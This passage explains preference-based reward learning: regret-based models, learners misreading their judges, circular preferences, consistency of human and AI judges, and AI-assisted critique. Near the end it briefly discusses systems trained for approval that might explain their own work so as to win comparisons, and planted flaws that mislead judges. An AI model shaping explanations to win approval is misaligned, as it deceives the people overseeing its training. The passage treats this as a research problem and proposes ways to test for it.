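People can also misjudge what something will lead to, even when they can see all of it. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from hidden information. A customer may be happy with a shop assistant's advice at the end of the conversation and unhappy a week later, when the product turns out not to do what they need. The paper argues that advice should be judged by how the person's decision works out after the conversation, which an immediate comparison can't take into account.

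### When the learner misreads the judge

The learner can draw the wrong conclusion even when a person sees everything, knows which clip is better and says so. The Bradley-Terry model, as usually applied, assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) argues that people pay more attention to how good the decisions in each clip were.

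Suppose a delivery van starts five steps from a door. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for reaching the door. In one clip the van takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will pick each clip equally often. Most people would surely pick the clip where the van gets closer.

Knox and colleagues propose using regret, which measures how much reward the behaviour threw away. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ is

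$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

V* is the total reward that the best behaviour would collect from a given situation onwards, and the sum is the reward within the clip. At the start, the van can collect at most 10 − 5 = 5. After two steps towards the door it can still collect 7, so its regret is 5 − (−2 + 7) = 0. After two steps away it can collect only 3, so its regret is 4. With regret in place of total reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98 per cent chance that the person picks the first clip.

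When outcomes depend on luck, Knox and colleagues define regret by the average result of each action. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas a model based on total reward would predict a preference for the clip in which the ticket wins.

A learner with the wrong model can become certain of something false. In another of the paper's examples, one clip ends just before a speeding car would hit a brick wall. In the other, a car scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. People will probably prefer the second clip, but a learner that adds up the reward within each clip counts a scrape in the second and nothing bad in the first, because the crash would come after the clip ends.

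Suppose the learner starts by assigning a 99 per cent probability to the true hypothesis, that a scrape loses 2 points, and 1 per cent to the false hypothesis that a scrape earns 2 points. Its model gives a 12 per cent chance that someone picks the escape under the true hypothesis and an 88 per cent chance under the false one. After five people pick the escape, the learner assigns a 99.6 per cent probability to the false hypothesis.

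Unlike the robot whose hypotheses left out joint damage, this learner had the true reward among its hypotheses from the start, and every answer it received was sensible. The mistake was in the likelihood, the rule that connects rewards to answers, so each new answer of the same kind makes the learner more confident in the wrong reward. A comparison between two cars on an open road, one of which drifts into the wall, would shift its belief back toward the true reward. But a learner that is already 99.6 per cent sure may not ask for that comparison, because it expects little information from the answer.

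To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 Mechanical Turk workers a game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. The workers then compared pairs of short clips, making 1,812 comparisons in total. Regret predicted their answers better than total reward did, with an average penalty of 0.57 against 0.62, while guessing would give 0.69. These penalties correspond to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of 57, 54 and 50 per cent, so regret was still a weak model.

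With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the total-reward model, but with 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, which led to worse driving than random movement without them.

The regret model requires the learner to work out the best behaviour under every reward function it considers, which takes a lot of computing. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, but they often can't when they couldn't do the task themselves.

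Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how people answer instead of changing the preference model. They wanted people to keep the same goal but report it in the way the model assumes. In one experiment, they showed people each clip's total reward or regret, which is impossible in practice because the reward is unknown. In another, they trained people to judge by one rule, and in a third they changed only the wording of the question.

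The first two methods brought people's answers close to the intended rule. But when trained people had to apply their rule to a new task in a follow-up experiment, their answers no longer fitted one of the rules, possibly because the training was too tiring. Changing the question required almost no extra resources and helped, but the effect was statistically clear only for some rules in some settings. The researchers also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they knew that a machine would learn from them.

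The distinction between regret and total reward matters less for a chatbot, because people usually compare two complete responses. It may matter more as developers train language models on tasks with many steps, where a judge might see only part of the work.

### Circular preferences

Even careful judges can have circular preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model can't represent. Suppose backflip A has the best landing and the least rotation, C has the worst landing and the most rotation, and B is in between on both. The judge cares most about rotation but can't see small differences in it, so they pick A over B and B over C because of the landings. When they compare A with C, the difference in rotation is obvious, so they pick C.

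Pooled answers can also be circular even when each person's answers are consistent. If one judge ranks the flips A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a consistency test for AI judges and also gave it to 20 graduate students. The students compared answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, making 15 pairs, and two students judged each pair, with the answers in opposite orders. The six answers came from language models of very different ability in the easy version, and from a single capable model in the hard version.

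| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with conflicting judgments | 14.5% | 33.2% |
| Judgments per question, out of 30, that would have to change to fit one ranking | 2.2 | 6.5 |

Most of the changes in the second row come from the conflicting judgments already counted in the first, not from circles in people's preferences. Every pair with conflicting judgments needs at least one change, which accounts for about 2.2 changes per easy question and 5.0 per hard one. Contradictions between pairs, including circles, add almost nothing for easy questions and about 1.5 changes per hard one. Different students saw the two orders, so the test can't separate people who contradict themselves from people who disagree with each other.

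The hard version is more relevant to training, because a learner usually compares several attempts by the same program. In a timing test, researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes for each hard comparison and 7.3 minutes for each easy one.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that figures like these make judges look worse than they are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, we should expect a judge to be inconsistent about nearly equal pairs, and those mistakes hardly affect the final ranking. Reversing a pair 4 points apart is strong evidence of a real error.

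In one study, six small language models judged 200 school texts and 200 student essays. When the order of the two texts in a pair changed, Gemma-3-4B kept the same verdict on only 22 per cent of pairs of school texts, while GPT-5.4-nano kept it on 78 per cent. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across all the models and both sets of texts, consistency on widely separated pairs predicted the quality of the ranking, while consistency on close pairs hardly did. None of the models produced a full cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and nearly all the contradictions between their verdicts on different pairs involved ties.

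The argument should apply to people too, although Brocai and Becker didn't test it on them. It is less reassuring for a learner that chooses its own questions. Some selection rules favor pairs that are nearly tied, so the learner collects many of the answers that people give least consistently. These answers may do little harm to the ranking of a fixed set of texts, but a program that learns by making many small improvements depends on close comparisons.

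If people's preferences really are circular, fitting a reward model hides this. Suppose people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time, B to C 70 per cent, and C to A 60 per cent. If the learner sees each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model puts A slightly ahead and B level with C. It predicts that people will choose A over C 60 per cent of the time, but they actually do so only 40 per cent of the time.

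Christiano proposed treating such comparisons as a game between two players. Each player submits a behaviour, and the player whose behaviour the person prefers wins. The learner looks for a way of playing that no opponent can beat more than half the time, rather than for the behaviour with the highest reward. In this example, it would play A a third of the time, B a sixth and C half. Against this mixture, an opponent who always plays A beats B often enough to make up exactly for losing to C, and an opponent who always plays B or C also breaks even.

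When one behaviour beats all the others, the learner always plays it, so the game gives the same result as maximising a reward. When preferences are circular, the learner avoids inventing a winner, but it treats the circle as what the judge really wants, even if the circle comes from misperception. The judge who couldn't see small differences in rotation has a consistent goal, and a learner that accounted for the limits of their eyesight would do better to find that goal than to alternate between three flips.

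### Helping the judge

The simplest way to help is to let people say that they can't tell. Christiano and colleagues and Knox and colleagues both offered this option and discarded the pairs for which people chose it, which at least kept guesses out of the training data. Neither group measured how much the option helped. A learner could also treat the answer as a request for more information and show another camera angle or the full log. The option doesn't help someone who has been fooled, such as by an empty log, because they think they can tell.

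People could also state how confident they are. If someone is 70 per cent sure that the first clip is better, the learner can count the answer as 0.7 of a vote for that clip and 0.3 for the other, much as it already splits ties. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 70 per cent confidence corresponds to a gap of 0.85 points and 95 per cent to a gap of 2.9. The answer would therefore also show how much better the clip is.

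Using people's reported confidence only works if it is reliable. People did badly when researchers asked them how many steps apart two lines were, and confidence may be no easier to report. Brocai and Becker mention asking annotators how close two texts are, but point out that this assumes people can estimate closeness reliably.

Longer clips have a clearer justification. If two clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no luck, regret and total reward make the same predictions. The best possible reward from the start is the same for both clips, and no reward remains to be collected at the end, so only the reward within each clip can differ. The clip of the speeding car would include the crash, and the learner would no longer conclude that scraping the wall was good. However, a judge who could compare two short clips in five seconds might need several minutes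 to compare two complete attempts.

More footage won't help when the judge doesn't know what to look for. Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people should train AI helpers by the same method and use them to evaluate the next system. For example, a helper could search for the existing image closest to a new picture, so that the person only has to compare the two. The helper's own task has to be easy enough for people to judge, or they will have the same problem when training the helper.

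The first substantial tests used written criticism. In 2022, Saunders, Leike and others at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. This is good evidence that help can let judges find more mistakes in short texts, where they can check each criticism against the original. It is weaker evidence that help would improve judgments of work in which people couldn't confirm a flaw even after someone had pointed it out.

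Help can make AI judges more or less consistent, depending on its form. Feng and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges gave conflicting judgments about 16 per cent less often when they first wrote down criteria for a question and then used the same criteria for every pair of answers. Panels of different models were usually a little more consistent than their best member. But when copies of one model debated the answers, they usually became less consistent. With one small model, debate raised the share of conflicting judgments on easy questions from 13 to 33 per cent.

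These tests measured consistency, so they could not detect a judge who falls for the same trick every time. They also involved no human judges. The 2026 experiment with the coffee-carrying robot did, and explanations that directed people's attention improved what the robot learned. However, that robot was not rewarded for getting people to choose a particular clip. If training rewards a system for approval, the most useful explanation of its own work may be one that makes it lose the comparison. Researchers can test for this by planting known errors and checking whether people with an AI helper find more of them, or only become more confident in their answers.
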